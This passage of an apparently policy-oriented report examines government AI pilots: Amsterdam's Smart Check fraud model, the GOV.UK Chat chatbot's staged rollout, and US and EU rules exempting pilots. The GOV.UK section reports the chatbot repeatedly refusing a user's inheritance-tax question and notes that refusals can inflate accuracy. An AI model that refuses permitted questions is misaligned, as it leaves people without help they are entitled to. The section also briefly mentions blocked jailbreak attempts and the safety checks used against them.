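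However, the team had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. It had good reason to check this, since the city's earlier Fraud Scorecard had treated parenthood as a sign of risk.

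### Experts approved and recipients objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

The Participation Council did not approve. This was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the model to it in autumn 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site with the city's own account of the project, it had three main objections:

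- **Discrimination.** The model at that stage used year of birth, and the council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory.
- **Proportionality.** Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought that processing personal data in this way was excessive.
- **Democratic control.** The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough openness or political oversight.

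The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. These changes partly answered the first objection. No bias test could settle the other two, because they were about whether the city should use such a model at all, however accurate it was. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted the whole council would ever have supported the project and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

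That emotion had a basis in recent events. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even after reweighting, a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The smaller the group, the harder the unfairness would be to detect.

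The elected city council could have decided whether the model was proportionate, but it learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### A live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. During the pilot, the city put all incoming applications through the model.

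*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes the procedure. If the model flagged an application, a member of the enforcement staff checked whether it needed investigation. If it did, a second member investigated and advised the income department, which made the final decision. Applications that the model did not flag went to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation. Staff could see which data had led to a label, and the city planned training and written instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too much.

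The two main accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened applications alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The register supports Lighthouse Reports because it places the human check after the model's label. If that is right, the city would have had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, and any difference could have come partly from a change in who was applying.

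The pilot was a live deployment under either account, because the label determined which department handled an application next. Nobody lost a benefit automatically, and the city could pay any delayed money later. A wrongly flagged person might have gone no further than the first check, but others could have faced questions about their bank account or a home visit, which the city could not undo.

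A shadow run would have been safer. The city had already shown in 2022 that investigators could check the model's flags without consequences for applicants, and it could have done the same with new applications in 2023. This would have taken more staff time, and the city would have learned less about how caseworkers responded to the labels, but it would probably have found the same problems. The objection about personal data would have remained, because the model would still have processed every application.

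### Bias in the opposite direction

The city had four goals for the pilot. Its own summary of the results is more favourable than the journalists' findings.

| Goal | City's summary | Findings of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect unlawful applications better | The model appeared to perform better than the old method | It was no better than caseworkers |
| Reduce the proportion of false positives | False positives decreased | The model flagged more people, and too many of them wrongly |
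| Reduce bias | Inconclusive | Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |
| Make decisions easier to explain | The algorithm made its reasons transparent | The city disclosed the model and its inputs |

The investigation is more convincing on the first two goals, because it explains its method and the city's summary gives no figures. The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. If the model flagged many more people, the share of them flagged wrongly could fall slightly while the number flagged wrongly rose.

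More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The cut-off of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for real use, which would explain the increase in flags. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The change in bias is harder to explain. In the 2022 test, the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot, the corrected model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. However, the team had not tried to correct for gender, and the reweighted model still showed the gap for men when the team tested it, so something else must have contributed. The applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged the cases differently. The change could also be due to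 chance, since 1,600 applications may be too few to measure differences between groups reliably.

Whatever the cause, the model's results on old applications did not predict its results on new ones. In the pilot, it was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. The city had stated in its public register entry that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on "almost all sensitive characteristics". When the city last edited the entry, in September 2025, it kept that claim and did not include the pilot's results.

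### The decision to stop

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to improve it. In early November 2023, De Zwart formally advised the city to end the project, arguing that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, announced later that month that he had decided to stop Smart Check. His reason was that the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council reviewed the evaluation and agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024.

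One named person therefore made the decision on evidence from the pilot, against the wishes of people who had worked on the model. None of the earlier launches had such a stop. However, the condition was poorly defined, because no test can prove that a model does not discriminate. In the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of 10 October to the local audit office about algorithms in general, the executive agreed to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out bias, and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future come to the executive for approval. Both steps would have been more useful before the pilot.

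### Did the gate work, or did it come too late?

Smart Check's supporters can argue that the process worked as intended. The city tested the model, tried it for a few months, found it did not work well enough and withdrew it before it could affect many more people. Australia's government, by contrast, expanded Robodebt despite clear warnings from its pilot.

A year before the pilot, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop the experiment. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, said that the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" it had opposed the experiment. The result did not confirm everything the critics had feared, since the people the model wrongly flagged more often were not migrants. But the objection about proportionality did not depend on the result and was as strong in March 2022 as in November 2023, and nobody with the authority to settle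 it had done so.

The gate at the end of the pilot worked, but the one before it was inadequate. Objections from affected people should not stop a project automatically, because some can be met by changing the design, as the removal of age showed. An agency can turn an objection about errors or bias into a criterion and test the system against it. If the objection is that the system should not exist, the system should not be used on a real case until elected representatives have answered the objection in writing. In Amsterdam this would have meant a city council vote in 2022. The council might have approved the pilot, but it would have had to explain why the benefits justified the intrusion.

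Stopping in 2022 would also have saved money. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the €500,000 is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. The total is less than the city had projected Smart Check would save in three months. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have used the money to hire people to contact residents in person.

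The city no longer has the same channel for such objections. On 12 December 2023, its executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the elected council did so through the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). The timing does not show that Smart Check was the reason.

Rollback was simple because the caseworkers were still there to resume the screening. But the city's own tests had found that the caseworkers were biased too, so Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the stop "a bit like no decision." Van der Vliet said recipients had always known the old process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

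## GOV.UK Chat: from prototype to national launch

GOV.UK Chat is an AI chatbot that answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had a prototype in July 2023 and opened the chatbot to every user of the government's phone app in March 2026. Unlike New York, which put its MyCity chatbot on a public website from the first day, GDS tried GOV.UK Chat on three limited groups before launch. After the first trial, GDS held the chatbot back because its answers were not accurate enough.

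### Five stages

The prototype's results come from *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024), and the two pilots' results come from *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) covers the release and launch, and *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) gives the number of app users.

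| Stage | Users | Questions | Who could use it | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | Invited users | Nearly 70% found it useful, but accuracy was too low | Improve it and test again |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | People who joined a waiting list from business pages | Some questions got no answer because of their wording | Add clarifying questions and test in the app |
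| App test, from October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | iPhone users with a test version of the app | 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied | Release it to all app users |
| Unannounced release, 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 by 14 May | Over 15,000 by 14 May | Any app user who opted in | Same performance as in the app test, according to GDS | Publicise it |
| Launch, 14 May 2026 | 563,000 registered app users could opt in | No separate figure | Any app user who opted in | No separate results | Keep improving it and explore a website version |

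The 2023 trial had five phases of about two weeks each. GDS kept the first three inside government, where colleagues tried to make the chatbot misbehave. It then tested the chatbot with a dozen users and finally invited 1,000. Most of the 157 people who answered a survey liked it, and on that result alone GDS would have had a reason to launch. However, experts checked a sample of answers and found they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases, the chatbot had presented false information as fact.

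The government was prepared to admit up to 15,000 people to the web pilot through links on 30 pages (*Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*, UK government). A waiting list let the team add users as capacity allowed (*We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, Government Digital Service, 2024).

GDS often combines the figures from the two pilots, citing more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, but about 90% of the questions came from the web pilot, which covered business topics and used an OpenAI model. By the app test, GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude models, and the chatbot answered questions on GOV.UK topics in general. Evidence from real users about the newer version, and about subjects such as childcare and pensions, therefore came mainly from 641 iPhone owners who were willing to install test software. They were probably more comfortable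 with technology than many of the retired people the launch publicity targeted.

The app test's satisfaction figures of 73% and 64% probably come from only 45 survey responses, since they match 33 and 29 people out of 45. In 2023 the figures were nearly 70% and just under 65%. Users do not seem to have become much more satisfied as accuracy improved, although 45 responses are too few to be sure.

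The March release resembled a limited release because few people knew about it, and GDS could watch how they used the chatbot before publicity brought in more users. But GDS did not choose who took part and does not appear to have capped the numbers.

### How the chatbot produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first looks up relevant text and a large language model then writes an answer from it. *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official transparency record for the chatbot, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describe the main steps:

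1. The software rejects a question that contains an obvious phone number, email address or bank card number.
2. A language model sorts the question. It may be a greeting, a request for advice, something harmful or a genuine question about guidance. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
3. A search finds passages that are close to the question in meaning, even if the wording differs. The database holds about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS leaves out pages likely to contain personal data and ranks current, authoritative documents higher.
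4. The model writes an answer from those passages, under instructions to ignore what it learned in training.
5. A further check by a language model looks for advice, an unsuitable tone or poor quality, and withholds an answer that fails.
6. The user sees the answer, with links to the pages behind it.

Even with official sources, the search may miss the page that contains an exception, or the model may leave the exception out. The database also lacks some detail. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* points out that the database excludes the manuals in which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, sets out how it interprets the rules.

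### From 76% to 90%

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Its assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, so an answer can fail without containing anything false. GDS says many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question.

During development, HMRC specialists scored the chatbot's tax answers, and the team compared its answers with examples written by GOV.UK's content designers. The team also used a second language model as a judge. The judge measures factual precision, which is the share of the chatbot's statements that are correct, and factual recall, which is the share of the facts in an ideal answer that the chatbot included. If an ideal answer contains five facts, and the chatbot gives four of them and adds nothing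 false, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. The answer may still mislead the user if the missing fact is an income limit.

GDS tests accuracy and completeness separately, but the headline figure combines them, so readers cannot tell how many of the remaining 10% of answers were false and how many were incomplete.

GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better AI models. In 2023 the chatbot sometimes failed because a GOV.UK page was too long for it to process. The team then divided pages at their headings, so that each passage kept its context, and improved the ranking of search results. It also added the sorting step and gave the model clearer instructions, including one to cite the pages it used. GDS has not published how much each change contributed, whether the 76% and the 90% come from the same questions, or how many answers the 90% is based on. Part of the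 rise could therefore reflect a different test.

### Refusals, delay and misuse

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope, leaving about one in eight unanswered. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the same set of questions, about 79% of in-scope questions receive an accurate answer. The answer rate and the accuracy rate need to be read together, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult questions.

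Refusing to answer is often safer, but it can leave people without help. A writer for the consumer group Which? asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot would not answer. It is designed not to give advice, so GDS may count such questions as out of scope. If so, these refusals would not lower the 88%.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that users accepted this and still saved time, though they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. The average does not show how long the slowest answers took, and it leaves out the time a careful user spends opening the links. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest. It would then have to redesign some of the safety checks, presumably because they now examine the whole answer before the user sees any of it.

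During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and reported that its safeguards stopped them all. This is good evidence that the safeguards can handle the misuse ordinary users try, but weaker evidence that they can stop skilled attackers. The count would also miss any successful attempt that nobody noticed. The government's AI Security Institute tested the chatbot too and judged it resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. These results don't measure how often the chatbot gives wrong answers to honest questions, which is a more likely problem.

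### Warnings and live monitoring

New users see three short screens that explain what the chatbot is for, warn them that AI can make mistakes and describe how GDS uses their conversations. Every answer includes links so users can check it.

GDS tested whether such warnings work, which New York does not appear to have done. *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some people believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, while others thought they could spot any mistake. GDS replaced a page of warnings with a series of timed messages that explained why AI makes errors. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that an answer could be inaccurate. This was a large improvement on earlier tests, although GDS had changed how it asked the question. GDS later shortened the messages for the phone app and does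 not appear to have published a comparable figure for them.

While the chatbot is in use, software tracks its performance and flags possible safety or quality problems for staff to review. The team can also read conversations through an internal system. The Government Digital Service (GDS) keeps these conversations for 12 months and groups each user's questions under a code linked to their sign-in, according to its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice. GDS is therefore better placed than New York to find out who received a particular wrong answer.

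Automated monitoring may still miss an incomplete answer, because every statement in it can match an official page. GDS has not published a level of error at which it would suspend the chatbot.

### The grounds for launch

GDS does not appear to have published an accuracy threshold before it decided to release the chatbot. In January 2024 it referred to the "highest level of accuracy" that GOV.UK demands, and in November the government mentioned "high accuracy standards", but neither gave a number. The transparency record states that the chatbot beats industry standards but does not specify a pass mark. A member of the House of Lords later asked how well the chatbot worked. The minister's reply of 9 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described testing and safeguards but gave no accuracy figure.

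The decision also came well before the evidence was public. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) announced on 16 December that the chatbot would be added to the app in early 2026. *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (Government Digital Service, 2026) repeated the plan in January. The Government Digital Service published its main findings from the two pilots on 16 March, ten days before the release. Outsiders had little time to question the findings and no standard to judge them by.

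GDS's reasons for going ahead were that users found the chatbot helpful and quick, accuracy had risen, the safeguards had held and the system had coped with demand. By May it also reported that performance since the March release had matched the app test, though it published no new accuracy figure. These reasons are relevant, but most of them describe progress and do not explain why 90% accuracy was enough when an earlier level was not. If GDS had set a required accuracy level after the 2023 trial, readers could have seen whether the chatbot met it or GDS later changed it.

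Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council asked in a comment on the 2024 design post why GDS did not wait until chatbots stopped inventing facts. One answer is that people already ask commercial chatbots about government. GDS cited a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom in which 54% of adults said they used AI tools, and it reported that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used assistants on questions about government. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, tested general AI models on more than 22,000 such questions. The models were usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong, and one wrongly said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

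This is a good argument for people who would otherwise have asked a commercial chatbot, but it doesn't apply to those who would have read the official page or phoned a helpline. The transparency record describes the chatbot as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, and comparable to the site's search, but it does not compare how often each method leads people to the right answer. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to *AI is exposing the organisation* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026), a consultancy's essay. GDS has not published a comparison with helpline staff that would support his claim.

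GDS named its director of products and services as the official responsible for the system. But no service assessment of the chatbot appears to be public, and the transparency record shows no update since 7 October 2025. The record still describes a four-week test for up to 2,000 people, after which GDS would remove access.

### Correct answers that leave out a condition

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the launched chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. The table adds one answer from Which? and one from The Times, the second as retold by Bearing & Course Advisory.

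| Question | Chatbot's answer | Assessment | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need to file a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | Not on that basis, since the threshold is £10,000, but other factors may apply | Correct and useful | LITRG |
| Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No | Wrong, because the tax rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due on any gain | LITRG |
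| My pension is £33,000. Must I give back my heating payment? | No | Correct only if total taxable income is not over £35,000 | LITRG |
| Do I keep tax-free childcare if my income rises by £1,000 from £99,000? | Yes, no upper limit affects you at that level | Omitted the £100,000 threshold | The Times |
| How does tax on rental income work? | Gave the main allowance, reporting limits and deadline | Correct, but omitted that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses | Which? |

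The heating question shows how an incomplete answer can cause harm. Pensioners must repay the winter fuel payment if their total taxable income is above £35,000. Someone with a £33,000 pension and no other income can keep it, so "No" is correct for them, but someone who also receives £3,000 of taxable rent must repay. The chatbot opened with a firm "No", then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG warned that some people would stop reading after the "No".

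A marker could reasonably pass or fail this answer. It included the threshold, so it might score well on factual recall, but its first line was unsafe because the chatbot did not have the person's total income. The chatbot could have asked about other income before answering. After the web pilot, GDS added clarifying questions for ambiguous queries, but this query was clearly worded and lacked only a fact about the user.

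The childcare case is similar. An income of exactly £100,000 still qualifies, so the conclusion may have been right, but a parent who didn't know about the limit could lose the support by accepting a small pay rise.

GDS presents incomplete answers as a milder failure than invented facts. Many are harmless, such as an answer that omits a second way to apply. But if an answer leaves out a condition that would reverse it for the person asking, the omission can do as much harm as a false statement. It is also harder to notice, because everything the answer does say matches the official page. GDS could report serious omissions separately from minor ones.

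The tests do not disprove the 90% figure. LITRG found lower accuracy, but it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the official one and covered only tax, and it did not publish how many questions it asked. It chose common questions, so the errors are more worrying than they would be on obscure ones. Tax is also among the subjects people ask about most, so if the chatbot is weaker on tax than on other subjects, an average across all topics could overstate how well it serves its users.

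### Still "experimental" in August

The UK government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, said the chatbot offers "clear, reliable answers instantly". But three months after the launch, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called it "an experimental AI tool", as does the official user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (UK government, 2025).

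The chatbot was already a live deployment during the pilots, but GDS controlled how many people could take part and intended to remove access to the app test after four weeks. Since March 2026, any app user has been able to opt in, and GDS has announced no end date.

The label may still prompt some users to check an answer, but it gives no extra protection to those who don't. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms and conditions make users responsible for checking accuracy. Which? explains that someone who follows a wrong answer must still pay the tax they owe and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in rare cases, but only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it. The repeated warnings make it harder to argue that relying on an answer was reasonable, so the label may protect the government more than the user.

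GDS's latest published usage figures appear to be from 14 May. By then, 7,800 people had used the chatbot, about 1.4% of registered app users. They had asked about 2,100 questions a week, while some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. The government hopes the chatbot will relieve those call centres, but early use was too low to show whether it can. If a tenth of the answers fell short, up to 1,500 did so in the first seven weeks.

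In March GDS planned to start testing ways to put the chatbot on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. The August post gave no date for this and described a smaller next step, helping people with little experience of AI ask their first question. GDS is also exploring ways to pass users to departmental staff and to let the chatbot carry out simple transactions. Staff could help with questions that depend on personal circumstances. Transactions would need a new deployment gate, because a chatbot that overlooked an income limit could then submit a faulty application as well as give a misleading answer.

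## How the law treats trials and pilots

Calling a government AI system a pilot can change which rules apply to it. American federal agencies may exempt pilots from the safeguards they must apply to other high-impact AI. The European Union has separate rules for tests on real people, which limit how long a test can last and require testers to ask for consent. British police described their early uses of live facial recognition as trials, but when a man in Cardiff sued his local force, the Court of Appeal applied the ordinary law and ruled against the police.

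### Seven safeguards for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for US federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on their access to things like housing, jobs and government services. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so the memorandum would not have covered a system like Robodebt.

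Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
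6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

The impact assessment is the closest of these to a deployment gate. It compares the expected benefits with the existing process, and it covers data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. But OMB sets no pass mark and does not tell agencies to set their own, so the official could sign after poor test results. Agencies must also have a plan to stop using AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide what level is appropriate.

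The memorandum instructs agencies but gives the public no rights. Someone who lost a benefit because an agency skipped the testing could sue only under another law.

### The exemption for pilots

A pilot is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions:

1. It is of limited scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
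3. "When possible", people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

The memorandum does not define "limited". The invented benefits office could meet the first condition by using its tool on 5% of claims for three months. It could also argue that half of all claims for three years is limited, because the pilot excludes some claims and has an end date. The agency does not have to say in advance what it wants to learn or what result would make it stop.

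The right to opt out is weak for the people who may need it most. Someone who does not want to use a chatbot can usually telephone instead, but a claimant whose file goes through a fraud model may not know that the model exists, and arguably does not "interact" with it. The agency could also say that it cannot offer an opt-out because dishonest claimants would use it.

The fourth condition restores some of the protection, since an agency that could easily test a system should do so even in a pilot. But the memorandum does not specify who decides what is practicable, and it does not require the agency to record its reasons.

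A waiver is harder to obtain than a pilot's certification. To waive a practice, the chief AI officer must decide in writing, after assessing the particular system's risks, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memorandum requires none of these steps to certify a pilot, so an agency that cannot meet the safeguards has an incentive to call its system a pilot.

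Under OMB's reporting rules, these pilots count as already in use. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a pilot as a use that "has been deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity". For more detail, it cites the memorandum's paragraph on waivers instead of the one on pilots, probably by mistake.

The inventory includes questions about whether an agency has tested a system, assessed its impact and provided an appeal process, but agencies must answer them only for "fully deployed" high-impact uses. They must list high-impact pilots but do not have to answer those questions about them. The inventory records when a pilot started but not when it will end or how many people it affects, so the public cannot use it to check whether the pilot is limited in scale and duration.

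### How many high-impact pilots are there?

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, including 440 pilots and 445 high-impact uses, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is rebuilt from OMB's data file. The register does not give the number of high-impact pilots, but other figures help narrow the range.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the high-impact uses, including a voice bot for its call centres, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the VA listed only 21 pilots of any kind. There could therefore be at most 251 high-impact pilots across all agencies, even if all 21 VA pilots were high-impact and every high-impact use at other agencies was a pilot. The true number is probably much lower, and would be about 54 if pilots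 were as common among high-impact uses as in the whole inventory.

That estimate may also be too high. The Department of Justice has 114 high-impact uses, and most of its work at the pilot and pre-deployment stages is administrative or IT-related, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. OMB's file records both the stage and the impact of each use, so OMB could publish the exact count with each inventory.

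AI Analytics also found that, for any given safeguard, about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries had no answer, and that only 16 reported an established appeal process. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because agencies did not have to answer for many of the entries. In April 2026 VA had 90 high-impact uses in full deployment, so roughly 125 of its 215 entries were pilots, still in development or retired.

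Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a fairer measure because it covers only deployed systems. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. The public cannot tell from a blank field whether an agency skipped the work or did it without reporting it.

### What agencies did at the deadline

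Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices, or stop using it. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline, and the table shows some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
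| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others to "pre-deployment" or "retired" | The four no longer had to comply |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Neither tool had to comply |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
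| State | Retired a high-impact use that it had earlier listed as a pilot | Its two other high-impact uses gave no information about appeals |
| NASA | Kept one high-impact use | The independent review was incomplete |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update | Outsiders could not tell whether they had complied |

The deadline led several agencies to withdraw systems or supply missing information. None of the changes FedScoop describes turned a deployed system into a pilot. There is therefore little evidence so far that agencies are abusing the pilot exemption, although its wording would make abuse easy.

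Some agencies avoided the safeguards by deciding that a use was not high-impact. This may have been right for Copilot, a general office assistant. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumes they are. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argued that this can be hard to judge when software informs a person's decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

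Officials interpret "principal basis" differently even within the Department of Homeland Security. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses "not high-impact" if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled uses high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis.

Later decisions may take more systems out of the rules. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a revised directive lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Waivers must still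 be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that they need no independent review and have no expiry date.

### WISeR: a six-year test in six states

A test described as "limited" could still be broad. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, opened a test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, private companies use AI and clinical staff to decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them. The treatments include skin substitutes, some implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis.

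A licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment. CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save, adjusted for measures of quality, which gives them a reason to refuse too many requests. CMS cannot tell from savings alone whether the refusals were correct, but it could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests.

WISeR covers anyone in Original Medicare, the part the government runs directly, who seeks a listed treatment in those states. Several million people there have Original Medicare, although most will not need one of the treatments in a given year. Doctors can skip advance approval, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Patients cannot opt out. They could travel to another state for treatment or switch to a private Medicare plan, but private plans often require advance approval too.

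CMS has not publicly relied on the pilot exemption in M-25-21 for WISeR, but WISeR would arguably qualify. It covers only six states and is scheduled to end on 31 December 2031. CMS could say that an opt-out is not possible because the doctors who order the most unnecessary treatment would be the first to leave. An exemption that could apply to millions of people for six years does little to distinguish a pilot from ordinary use.

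WISeR's legal basis is the law that created CMS's Innovation Center, which lets the government set aside some Medicare rules to test new ways of paying for care. This law is stricter than M-25-21 in one respect, because it sets a go/no-go criterion for continuing a test. Once a test has begun, the government must change or end it unless it expects the test to save money without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending. Medicare's chief actuary must certify the expected effect on spending. The law does not say how soon the government must apply this criterion.

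The same law bars courts from reviewing the government's choice of a test, its scope or its length. Patients can still appeal if Medicare refuses to pay a claim, but they cannot use an appeal to challenge the whole test. Opponents have therefore turned to Congress. A House committee voted in September 2025 to deny funding for WISeR, but CMS launched the test on schedule four months later.

### Testing on real people under the EU's AI Act

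The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. However, this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporary use for the system's intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The exclusion would therefore cover an offline test on invented cases, but not a trial on real benefit claimants.

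The Act allows such tests for listed high-risk uses, including decisions about who may receive public benefits. If a test meets the Act's conditions, it does not count as putting the system into service, so the full high-risk duties do not yet apply. The pilot exemption in M-25-21 works similarly, but its conditions are looser on most points.

| Condition | Pilot under M-25-21 | Real-world test under the EU AI Act |
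|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The agency's own chief AI officer | A national market surveillance authority; in some countries, 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
| Time limit | "Limited" duration | Six months, with one extension of up to six months if the provider explains why |
| Consent | Opting in and out "when possible" | Informed consent, with a right to withdraw at any time without disadvantage; some police tests are exempt |
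| Reversibility | No specific rule | It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output |
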